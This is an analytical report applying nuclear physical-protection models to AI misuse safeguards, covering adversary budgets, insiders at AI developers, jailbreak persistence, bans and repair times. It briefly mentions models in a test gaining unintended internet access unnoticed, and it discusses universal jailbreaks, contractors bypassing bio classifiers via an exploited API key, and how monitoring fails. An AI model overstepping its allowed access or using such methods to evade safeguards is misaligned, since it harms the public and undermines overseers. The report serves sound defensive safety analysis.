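A simple model shows how money affects F. If each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability q and costs c, an adversary with a budget B can make B/c attempts, and

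F = 1 − (1 − q)^(B/c).

If each attempt costs ten cents and has a one in 10,000 chance of success, an adversary with $100 has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and one with $10,000 is almost certain to succeed. If account bans and identity checks raise the cost to $10 per attempt, the adversary with $10,000 has only about a 10% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts aren't, since a hundred variations on a bad idea may all fail for the same reason. Still, a developer can't judge whether a safeguard's failure rate is low enough without assuming some budget for the adversary. A profile of the design adversary therefore needs at least a rough budget, and the IAEA form's choice between "low" and "high" would be too vague for this calculation.

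Help from an open-weight model can be cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model completed fewer steps. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, which is the entire budget of the amateur in RAND's lowest category of model-weight thief.

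Computing power matters more to someone who wants to run the model privately. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. A company can easily rent a powerful enough server, and a criminal gang can afford to, but the server's owner will have a record of it. An adversary with only a good gaming computer has to wait for smaller models to improve. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for such machines matched the frontier within a year. The lag therefore depends on money. It is a few months for someone who can rent servers and up to a year for someone who wants privacy but can't rent them.

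### Tools outside the developer's control

A nuclear operator doesn't control the arms market, but its guards must be ready for automatic weapons because attackers can get them. Including a weapon in the description of an adversary makes the operator responsible for a defence that takes it into account, not for the weapon itself. AI developers may object that they can't answer for tools they don't control, but the same reasoning applies to them. Anthropic can't withdraw GLM-5.3 and OpenAI can't lock every university laboratory, but both can plan for attackers who use such tools.

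The comparison is weak in one respect. Attackers with better rifles still have to get through the plant's fence to reach the nuclear material, but a user with a good enough second model doesn't need the first one at all. Once a free model gives all the help that a closed model would, even perfect safeguards on the closed model no longer prevent the harm. The reply to the objection is strongest before then, while the adversary still needs something from the protected model.

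Nuclear regulation also covers threats that are too great for the operator. Under paragraphs 6.27 and 6.28 of the IAEA's guide, the state sets a level of adversary capability above which it takes the main responsibility for protection. Planners call adversaries above that level beyond design basis. The operator may still have to help, and the state must include these adversaries in its contingency plans. The IAEA lets each state choose the level, but the state must weigh factors such as cost and the effect on operations.

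AI developers have no settled dividing line of this kind. Zhang writes that British and American government bodies have recognised restricting open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to restrict them. A developer can reasonably say that it cannot stop a combination of its model with ten others. It should then state which combinations it has designed for, so that a government can see which ones remain.

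### Risk that other models already pose

Frameworks account for other models mainly by choosing a baseline, which is the help somebody could get anyway. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measures novices' gains against the tools of 2021. It also requires a tracked risk to be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the harm with existing tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The mention of cost comes close to making money an attribute, but OpenAI doesn't give an amount.

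The alternative is marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what is already available. Zhang notes that this comparison needs a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. It can also hide a gradual increase. If ten successive models each add one percentage point to a novice's chance of success, no single increase looks alarming, but together they add ten points.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to Zhang. Other open-weight models did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that releasing it could add new biological capabilities, and the company released it.

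The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. That last condition doesn't account for an adversary who uses both companies' models. OpenAI's safeguards could be stricter than the other developer's and still allow the help that the other developer's model can't provide.

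A fixed baseline of 2021 tools works well for the threshold actor because it prevents a developer from excusing a dangerous model by pointing to another developer's dangerous model. It would be a poor choice for the design adversary, who can use any tool available on the day of the attack. A developer could therefore give its novice a 2021 search engine when deciding whether a model needs safeguards, and the latest open-weight model when testing whether those safeguards work.

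## Help from insiders

Some kinds of help are hard to buy because only people who work for the developer can give them. An employee may be able to switch off a classifier for one customer, approve a false application, or explain what the monitoring team looks for. The American nuclear rule assumes that attackers may have inside help, a possibility that AI developers rarely mention when they describe misuse.

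### Kinds of insider

In *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), the IAEA defines an insider as someone with authorised access to a nuclear site, its activities or its sensitive information who could commit or assist a crime against the site. Insiders have up to three advantages over outsiders: access to places and systems, authority over work and other staff, and knowledge of how the site operates. An insider may need only one of these. In the IAEA's example, a manager at headquarters with little access to the plant could still issue a false delivery order.

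A passive insider, who only provides information, would probably stop if there was a high chance of being identified. An active insider, who takes part, may or may not be willing to use violence. Active insiders who avoid violence might accept the risk that someone notices the act, but probably not the risk of being identified. The IAEA therefore considers a non-violent insider neutralised once identified, whereas guards have to stop a violent one by force.

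An outsider may blackmail insiders into helping, or trick them into clicking a link that gives away their password. The IAEA doesn't count an unwitting insider as an adversary, because that person has no harmful intent, but the damage can be just as great.

The IAEA's definition of an insider is broader than the NRC's, which leaves out police and rescue forces. The IAEA tells operators to consider vendors, contractors, inspectors and emergency responders who have occasional authorised access.

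### Two-person rules and separate duties

Fences and locks do little to stop an insider who has a key, so the IAEA mainly advises limiting what any one person can do. Separation of duties means dividing work so that nobody has all the access, authority and knowledge that a harmful act requires. On computers, each user gets only the privileges the job requires. Operators can also let workers into a critical area only during their own shifts.

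Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must be present whenever anyone works with the most dangerous material. Each needs a clear view of the other and of the material, and enough training to recognise an unauthorised action. The rule stops working if the two become complacent, perhaps because they are old friends, so the IAEA advises managers to rotate the pairs.

If one in every thousand approvers would knowingly let something dangerous through, a rule requiring two independent approvers to agree would fail only about once in a million cases. But two approvers working together defeat the rule, and a forged application that fools one will often fool the other. The IAEA admits that testing for collusion is hard because insiders can combine in so many ways, and suggests evaluating the measures that prevent collusion instead.

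Physical barriers slow intruders to give guards time to arrive, but an insider with valid login details may face no delay. For computer systems, the IAEA therefore emphasizes prevention, detection and response more than delay. It wants sites to record every attempt to reach a sensitive system and to review minor anomalies together. It also advises them to assume that someone on the response team could be the adversary. An AI developer has the same problem if the reviewer who receives an alert is the person it concerns.

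### Insiders at an AI developer

The people who could help someone misuse a model have different combinations of access, authority and knowledge.

| Insider | Main advantage | Help they could give |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Access to internal models, some with fewer restrictions than the product | Put the questions themselves and pass on the answers |
| Staff who grant exemptions | Authority to loosen safeguards for a customer | Approve a false application |
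| Safeguards and monitoring staff | Knowledge of what the classifiers miss, authority over alerts | Describe the defences or dismiss an alert |
| Contractors who rate or test models | Access to models, sometimes without filters | Much the same as researchers, often after weaker vetting |
| Staff of a cloud provider | Access to the computers that run the model | Possibly copy the weights or interfere with records |

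Approved outside users are a separate group from insiders. After vetting an application, a developer may give a university virologist a version of the product with looser filters. The virologist can misuse that access or lend it to somebody, but can't approve other customers or see which accounts the monitoring team is watching. An insider who grants exemptions can turn any number of outsiders into approved users.

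An AI profile can leave out willingness to use violence, which matters a great deal to nuclear guards but makes almost no difference to a classifier. The distinction between willing, coerced and deceived insiders is more useful. All three might grant the same exemption, but different measures prevent it. A confidential way to report threats helps employees who are being blackmailed, and better checks on applicants' documents help employees avoid being deceived. Neither measure does much to stop a willing insider, so a second approver is useful.

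### Fifty thousand contractors

The best-documented gap of this kind is at Anthropic, which disclosed it in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 until April 2026 the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

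Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many vendors could not have screened out even the actors in its less demanding weapons scenario, and that such an actor could probably have got a job at one of them, for example as a red-teamer. An outsider who can get hired this way doesn't need to recruit an insider.

Anthropic had a model search every message people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from authorised red-teaming, leaving 62 others. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

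That is fairly reassuring, but the search also shows why malicious insiders are hard to find. Nearly 95% of the flagged transcripts came from people whose job was plausibly to ask such questions. A dishonest red-teamer's requests would look much like an honest colleague's, and the staff who checked the results read only a small sample of the red-teaming transcripts.

In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off this access the day it found out, but it had been open for several weeks.

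### Anthropic's insider clauses

Anthropic's written policy includes measures against insiders who might steal model weights, but little about insiders who might help others misuse a model. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it now uses for models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. To protect the weights, it planned to require approval from several people, end permanent high-level access, set up an insider threat programme and plant fake weights as bait. Before exempting an outside partner from the misuse safeguards, it planned to check whether the partner was trustworthy and had a beneficial purpose. It described no similar check on the employee who approves the exemption.

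The policy that took effect that month partly addressed internal use. It required models open to the public to pass intensive red-teaming, and it required access controls and monitoring for internal use and for trusted users.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, narrowed the range of insiders covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. Even a careless new engineer with the right permissions would count. The standard still covered employees without such access, but not the people best placed to take the weights.

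Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. The weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak that works on almost any question than from theft. Only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal the weights, so those employees didn't affect the overall risk much. The other threshold linked to the standard was about AI systems sabotaging the company's work, which generally doesn't depend on theft.

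The argument about numbers is reasonable for a small staff but weak for a large one. If one person in 100,000 would abuse such a position, the chance of including at least one such person is about 0.2% for a team of 200 and about 39% for a group of 50,000. Unlike the team, the contractors couldn't reach the weights, but they didn't need them to use a model without its biological classifiers. Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards in the same month as version 2.2.

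Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Version 3.4 (2026), goes much further at its highest threshold, which covers models that could automate research. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. The developer has to account for internal tools that are less restricted than the product and for people who modify a model without permission. Anthropic suggests an internal usage policy, backed by compartmentalisation, controls or monitoring that would restrict even the chief executive.

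Anthropic only recommends this to the industry, but it promises to delay development if necessary in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a model past this threshold, it will require a strong argument for safety along the lines of its recommendations. If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will match or exceed their protections. The insider recommendation could become much firmer in either case. Anthropic doesn't mention insiders for its two weapons thresholds, where the feared actors are outside users.

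Anthropic's plan for the highest threshold is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for, among other things, concerning behaviour by human staff. How well this works depends on whether anyone notices what is in the logs. Mowshowitz, in a commentary also called *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), points out that models in one of the company's tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times, which nobody noticed until a large review afterwards. Although this case involved models, an employee's misuse could go unnoticed in the same way.

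A smaller change in version 3.4 deals with passive insiders. Anthropic used to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, because some of the information is too sensitive for a growing company to circulate widely. The IAEA similarly advises sites to restrict anything that reveals weaknesses in their security. The drawback is that fewer employees can check whether the reports are honest.

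*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's work on new controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such controls may also inconvenience a dishonest employee, but it is harder to stop someone who intends to get around them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's public documents also treat insiders mainly as a security matter, and its misuse tiers don't mention an accomplice on the staff. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as after release. Before release, the people who can misuse a model are mostly employees, contractors and invited testers, so meeting that requirement takes an insider profile, which OpenAI doesn't provide.

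Insiders first appear at level 3 of RAND's categories, on which Google DeepMind bases its security levels, so it isn't clear whether Google's "Security Level 2+" covers them. In September 2025 Google extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. The extension covers risks from a model before customers have it, but it doesn't describe an employee who helps an outsider get past the safeguards.

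### One novice with three kinds of help

Suppose a hosted model's safeguards stop a lone novice with a basic technical background and $100. In the second case below, the novice gets help from a passive insider, who describes the defences. In the third, an active insider can approve an exemption from the classifiers. The novice's knowledge and budget are the same in all three cases.

| Safeguard | No insider | Passive insider | Active insider |
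|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Hold | Hold, unless the insider knows of an unpatched jailbreak | Hold only if the exempt account gets a model with the same training to refuse |
| Classifiers | Hold | Weaker | Fail |
| Monitoring | Holds | Weaker | Holds only if the developer still logs the account and somebody else reviews it |
| Account bans | Hold | Weaker, because they depend on monitoring | Hold only if monitoring does |
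| Access checks | Hold | Weaker, because the novice knows what approvers look for | Fail |

The passive insider saves the novice a lot of guesswork. In the earlier budget example, $100 bought about a 10% chance of getting through. If the insider's advice makes each attempt ten times as likely to work, the same $100 buys about a 63% chance. The developer can make the advice less useful by changing its defences often. This also helps against former employees, who lose their passwords when they leave but remember how the system worked.

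With an active insider's help, the novice doesn't have to get past the classifier, because it is off. Another thousand hours of red-teaming the classifier therefore wouldn't test this case. The developer would have to test the approval process instead, perhaps by submitting false applications or asking a trusted employee to try to push one through. Requiring a second approver would restore the access check unless the two approvers colluded or an applicant fooled both. Exemptions that expire and logs that the approver can't turn off would limit the damage.

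A poor, isolated novice probably can't bribe an engineer, so the example needs another credible route to inside help. The insider might be a relative, or the novice might have fooled an approver with forged documents. Given the contractor platforms, getting hired may be the most realistic route. None of these requires much money or specialist knowledge, so by the one-attribute test a profile should specify inside help, at least for classifiers, monitoring and access checks.

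### The 2001 anthrax letters

An expert insider may not need accomplices or an AI model to carry out an attack. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others became ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010 without a trial.

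The FBI used genetic evidence to link the letters to a flask of spores in Ivins's care, and cited the unusual late-night hours he had spent in the laboratory before the attacks. A National Academies committee reviewed the science in 2011. It agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which laboratories used in research, and that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source. But it found the link less conclusive than the Justice Department had claimed, and wrote that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt, and the FBI replied that its case rested on the whole investigation.

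So the case doesn't prove what one expert with lawful access can do. Still, whoever sent the letters had a laboratory strain and the skill to use it, which makes someone with laboratory access a likely suspect even if the FBI named the wrong person. The investigation also supports the IAEA's warning that an insider is hard to pick out from colleagues after the event, because the FBI spent years pursuing another scientist, whom the government later cleared.

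Someone like the person the FBI described would be a poor threshold actor, because a model adds little to what an anthrax specialist already knows. That person is more troubling as a design adversary, because an AI developer reviewing their application for looser filters would see a real job, relevant publications and a sensible reason to ask. The applicant would be an insider at the laboratory but only an approved outside user of the model, so a second approver at the AI company would probably agree with the first.

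### Whether insiders belong in a misuse profile

A developer could answer that insiders are a matter for its security team, which already vets staff, records access and investigates suspicious behaviour. The EU's code of practice also covers insiders under its security goal, and a second set of rules might leave it unclear who is responsible. The security team probably should run most of the measures against insiders.

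Security standards for AI developers mostly aim to prevent theft, and an employee who grants a false exemption takes nothing. The Next Web reports that when the contractors got their API key, nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached the core network. Under a standard concerned only with theft, that would be a success, although people had used a powerful model without its biological classifiers. On the misuse side, Anthropic admitted in its August report that its February risk assessment had also failed to consider the platforms as a source of risk, and it lowered its opinion of how safe its models had been at the time.

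Nuclear operators keep insiders in their attack scenarios even though another department vets the staff. The IAEA wants those scenarios to include insiders and outsiders working together. An AI developer could likewise have its security team run the controls while its misuse testers assume that some of them have failed.

Not every test needs to assume a corrupt chief executive. A developer can reasonably plan on its own for a dishonest approver or a talkative contractor. But a chief executive can overrule or dismiss most of the people who would enforce the rules, so protection against a corrupt one probably has to come from the board, an outside auditor or the government.

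## Time and persistence

The fences and doors at a nuclear site only have to delay attackers until the guards arrive. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, describe this as increasing the adversary's task time. Delay alone does little, because undetected attackers can spend all night on a steel door. Detection helps only if the remaining delay is longer than the guards' response time. If an alarm sounds when the attackers need three more minutes and the guards are four minutes away, the guards arrive a minute late.

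### The probability of interruption

Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, turned this rule into a calculation that could run on a programmable pocket calculator. The name stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, and Bennett worked at Sandia. The result is the probability of interruption, the chance that the guards hear of an attack while they still have time to reach it. For a path with one sensor, *EASI Model*, an appendix to the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, builds it from three probabilities:

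P(I) = P(D) × P(C) × P(R|A).

P(D) is the chance that the sensor detects the attackers, P(C) is the chance that the alarm reaches the guards, and P(R|A) is the chance that the guards arrive in time once they have the alarm. Both sides' times vary, so EASI estimates the last term with a normal distribution:

P(R|A) = Φ((T − G)/σ).

T is the average time the attackers still need after passing the sensor, G is the guards' average response time, and σ is the combined standard deviation of the two times. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives 50% when the two averages are equal.

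Suppose the sensor detects 90% of intruders and 95% of alarms get through. After detection, the attackers need five minutes on average, the guards need four, and σ is one minute. The guards then arrive in time in 84% of cases, and P(I) is about 72%. If the attackers bring a better saw and need only three minutes, the guards arrive in time in 16% of cases and P(I) drops to about 14%, even though the sensor works as well as before.

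With several sensors along the path, EASI adds up the same product for each one, multiplied by the chance that every earlier sensor missed the attackers:

P(I) = Σᵢ P(Dᵢ) × P(Cᵢ) × P(R|Aᵢ) × Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − P(Dⱼ)).

*Path Analysis*, a 2011 Sandia training exercise, has students find the critical detection point, which is the last place on the attackers' path where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to reach them. A perfect camera beyond that point adds almost nothing to P(I), the probability that the guards interrupt the attack. Reaching the attackers doesn't guarantee beating them, so planners multiply P(I) by the chance that the guards win the fight.

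Attackers who lose that fight rarely get another try. That may be why the IAEA's model table lists persistence only for cyber attackers, who can try again soon after failing.

### The same race on an AI service

On an AI service, the adversary's task is to get enough help for the project. A classifier or a monitoring system may detect the attempt, and the developer responds by banning the account and repairing whatever flaw let the requests through. The developer wins the race if

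time to get enough help > time to detect + time to ban and repair.

A user whose project needs 60 dangerous answers would take 20 days to collect them with a jailbreak that yields three a day. If the developer notices after five days and takes one more to respond, the user would have 18 answers.

Nuclear guards can recover stolen material before it leaves the site. A developer that bans a user after 18 answers can't take those answers back, and the user can open another account, find another jailbreak and continue from the nineteenth question.

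OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names "persistent probing" as the main way the company expects people to seek help with biological weapons. OpenAI worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer of safeguards, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow that down. Its cyber threat model also lists repeated attempts and accounts stolen from trusted users. So OpenAI considers persistence, although its published tiers leave it out. The system card doesn't specify how many attempts or months the safeguards should withstand.

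OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-5.6 gives a reason to expect delay to work well against cyber attacks. Useful help takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's cost "increases exponentially". That is true if one failure ruins the whole run. With a 90% chance of success at each turn, an attacker would get through 50 turns without a failure only about 0.5% of the time. But an attacker who can retry failed turns would need about 56 tries to complete all 50, which is too few extra tries to be much of a deterrent. OpenAI's argument therefore holds only if failures set the attacker back, through bans or lost work. It also fails against a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, and OpenAI says it concentrates on blocking those.

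### A safety case built on time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models the race in detail. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The novice works alone, has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on an attempt. This profile is fuller than those in most frameworks because it includes the number of people, their money and a minimum time.

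The developer gives testers a set of harmful requests and records how long each tester takes to get them answered. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for how helpful it is compared with the unprotected model's answer. Constant bans would waste the testers' time, so the developer lets them carry on, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. A second team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust it for illegal methods the team can't use.

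Clymer and colleagues turn these times into an estimate of yearly risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average harm from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the actor spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how long actors are willing to spend.

Safeguards enter the model as extra time. Someone who makes Q requests a day to an unprotected model needs r/Q days for r requests. With safeguards, the same person also spends E(r) days getting past them, so

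p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The actor reaches the same chance of success, but later. The developer calculates uplift by subtracting the risk that would exist if nobody had the model.

In this model, f(t) is persistence. Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, and each has no chance of success before 30 days of work with an unprotected AI model and a 20% chance after that. If half of them last 30 days, one attempt a year succeeds on average. If safeguards add 60 days, for a total of 90, the average falls to 0.2 successes a year when one novice in ten lasts that long, and to 0.6 when three in ten do. The safeguards and the novices' knowledge are the same in both of these cases, so the threefold difference in risk is due to persistence.

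Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the estimate. They admit that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. They assume that success takes at least two weeks, that attempts are spread evenly at a fixed yearly rate, and that each attempt is independent of the others. They also assume that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The last two assumptions are that novices ask the protected model the same questions in the same order as they would ask an unprotected one, and that they ask a fixed number of questions a day and would gain little from asking more.

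That last assumption is one of the weaker ones. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak on Monday could ask every question that afternoon and save the answers, so a fix on Tuesday would come too late. In the example, experts judge that novices wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. This is plausible for troubleshooting, because nobody knows on Monday which experiment will fail on Thursday, but less plausible for general instructions. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since one jailbreak posted online helps every actor at once.

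The imaginary developer keeps testing after release. It retrains its models against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, pays people who report them, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to fix the problem or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because actors still have to do the rest of the work.

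The paper describes the month as arbitrary and its uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no new actors, which seems optimistic if news of it spreads widely. Most importantly, the argument works only for slow projects. The paper leaves harms that need few requests, or that arrive within days, as an open question.

Cyber attacks can fall into that gap. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working attack within 12 hours. A developer that gives itself a month to respond could not count on interrupting an attacker with the same access.

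### Coming back after a ban

A short calculation shows how much persistence can matter when bans are the main response. Suppose each attempt to get past the safeguards succeeds with probability p = 0.01. If it fails, the developer bans the account with probability d = 0.2, and otherwise the user tries again. The user can succeed on the first attempt, or fail, escape a ban and succeed on the second, and so on. Adding up these possibilities gives the chance that one account ever succeeds:

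s = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)) = 0.01 / 0.208 ≈ 4.8%.

The average account lasts about five attempts. A developer that looked only at single accounts might be fairly happy with these numbers.

But a user who returns under new identities, 20 in all, succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − s)²⁰ ≈ 63%.

The user has learned nothing about biology or hacking in the meantime. The only difference is that a ban no longer ends the project.

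How long this takes depends on the identity checks. If a new identity takes three days to arrange, a user who gives up after a week uses three accounts and has about a 14% chance of success. A user who continues for two months uses all 20. If the checks raise the wait to a month, using 20 identities takes more than a year and a half. A credible lone novice might not persist that long, but the resellers that replaced banned accounts for those copying Anthropic's models show that organisations with money can.

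The calculation treats every attempt and every account as independent, with the same p and d throughout. The table below shows how the result changes if these assumptions are wrong or if the developer changes its defences. Each row differs from the starting case in one respect.

| Case | Chance of success with 20 identities |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 63% |
| The developer bans after 40% of failures instead of 20% | 39% |
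| The developer links ten of the 20 accounts to earlier ones and closes them before use | 39% |
| After each ban there is a one in five chance that the developer recognises the person for good | 20% |
| The user learns from each account, and p rises by a tenth every time | 93% |
| One user in ten has p = 0.1 and the other nine have no chance at all | 10% |

Recognising the person works much better than banning accounts faster. In the fourth row, even a user with unlimited identities has only about a 20% chance of succeeding, because the developer eventually shuts them out. The human reviewers in Clymer and colleagues' example could have a similar effect, since they report the worst cases to the police. Spreading use over several people would weaken this defence.

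The user in the fifth row gains some expertise in getting past safeguards, but not in the weapon. Under a framework that defines a novice by biological knowledge, this person would still count as a novice after the twentieth account.

The last row shows the risk of multiplying small probabilities too confidently. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but it comes from a few users who have found an approach that works and many who never will. Extra accounts don't help the nine users without a working approach, and the one who has it would probably have succeeded with far fewer than 20. A developer therefore needs to know whether its 1% comes from luck that anyone might have or from a few good methods. Red teams can find out by letting the same testers return many times and checking whether those who failed at first ever succeed.

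### How long a jailbreak takes

Published measurements mostly concern universal jailbreaks, because a long project needs more than one lucky answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known flaw to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort. By then, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

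Effort also depends on the type of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives figures of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A misuse profile with a single time limit for all types of harm would therefore fit most models poorly.

The 2026 figures for cyber attacks are no higher. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. In February 2026, the institute published an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.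 Automation makes hours of human effort a less useful measure, because a patient person can leave a program running.

OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten such requests would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model if the outcomes were independent, although classifiers might still block it. OpenAI's system card describes another test that accounts for persistence by giving automated attackers n attempts and counting the model as successful only if it withstands all n. A developer could use the same test with an n taken from its profile of the design adversary.

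Bounty programmes involve many more hours of effort. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic ran on an early version of its classifiers. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then opened a later version to the public for about a week in February 2025. Participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels, one of them using a universal jailbreak.

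The figures of 3,000 hours and seven hours measure different things. The first programme's 3,000 hours were spread across 183 active participants, an average of only about 16 hours each. It is hard to judge persistence from total hours without knowing how many people contributed.

The institute's experts also had unusual advantages. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave them prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some enforcement so that the experts could examine parts of the system separately. An outsider would have none of this help and would lose time to bans. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours. Clymer and colleagues' time penalty is meant to account for the time lost to bans, but the published hours don't appear to include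 one.

The figures also depend on what counts as a jailbreak. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic disputed a jailbreak claimed soon after the launch of Claude Fable 5. The company found that the model hadn't produced some of the examples and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

An adversary may not need hours to find a jailbreak, because once an expert publishes a universal one, a novice can copy it in minutes. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks accounts for this. It gives the top discoverability score to a technique that is already public, and zero to one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps secret. Patience can therefore partly replace skill, since a novice may only need to wait for someone else to find a jailbreak and then use it before the developer fixes it.

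### How long a repair takes

Much less is public about how quickly developers fix jailbreaks. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI fixed two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day after American government testers reported them. Those were security flaws that could have let an attacker impersonate a user, so the figure may not apply to misuse jailbreaks, where the repair can involve retraining a classifier without blocking more legitimate customers. OpenAI says it has a round-the-clock programme for responding to new jailbreaks and retests its models against old ones. Anthropic invites reports through the bounty platform HackerOne, and its draft scale allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that will take a long time to patch. Neither company gives typical repair times in these documents.

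OpenAI updated its safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks reported to it, but the institute still expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

If an adversary starts looking for a new jailbreak only when the last one is repaired, the search time and the repair time together determine how often the adversary has one that works. Suppose the developer notices every new jailbreak at once and repairs it in 24 hours, and an expert needs seven hours to find the next. The expert has a working jailbreak for 24 of every 31 hours, or 77% of the time. For a novice who needs 700 hours, the share is about 3%. Halving the repair time to 12 hours would cut the novice's share to under 2% but the expert's only to 63%, so against a skilled and persistent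 team the developer gains more by making jailbreaks harder to find.

The assumption of instant detection is optimistic. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly could have it for months, because the developer can start work on a fix only after noticing the jailbreak.

### When nobody is watching

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without sending requests to the developer. In EASI's terms, the probability of detection, P(D), is therefore zero, and so is the probability of interruption, however long the barriers would take to cross. Openly releasing the weights has the same result. According to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

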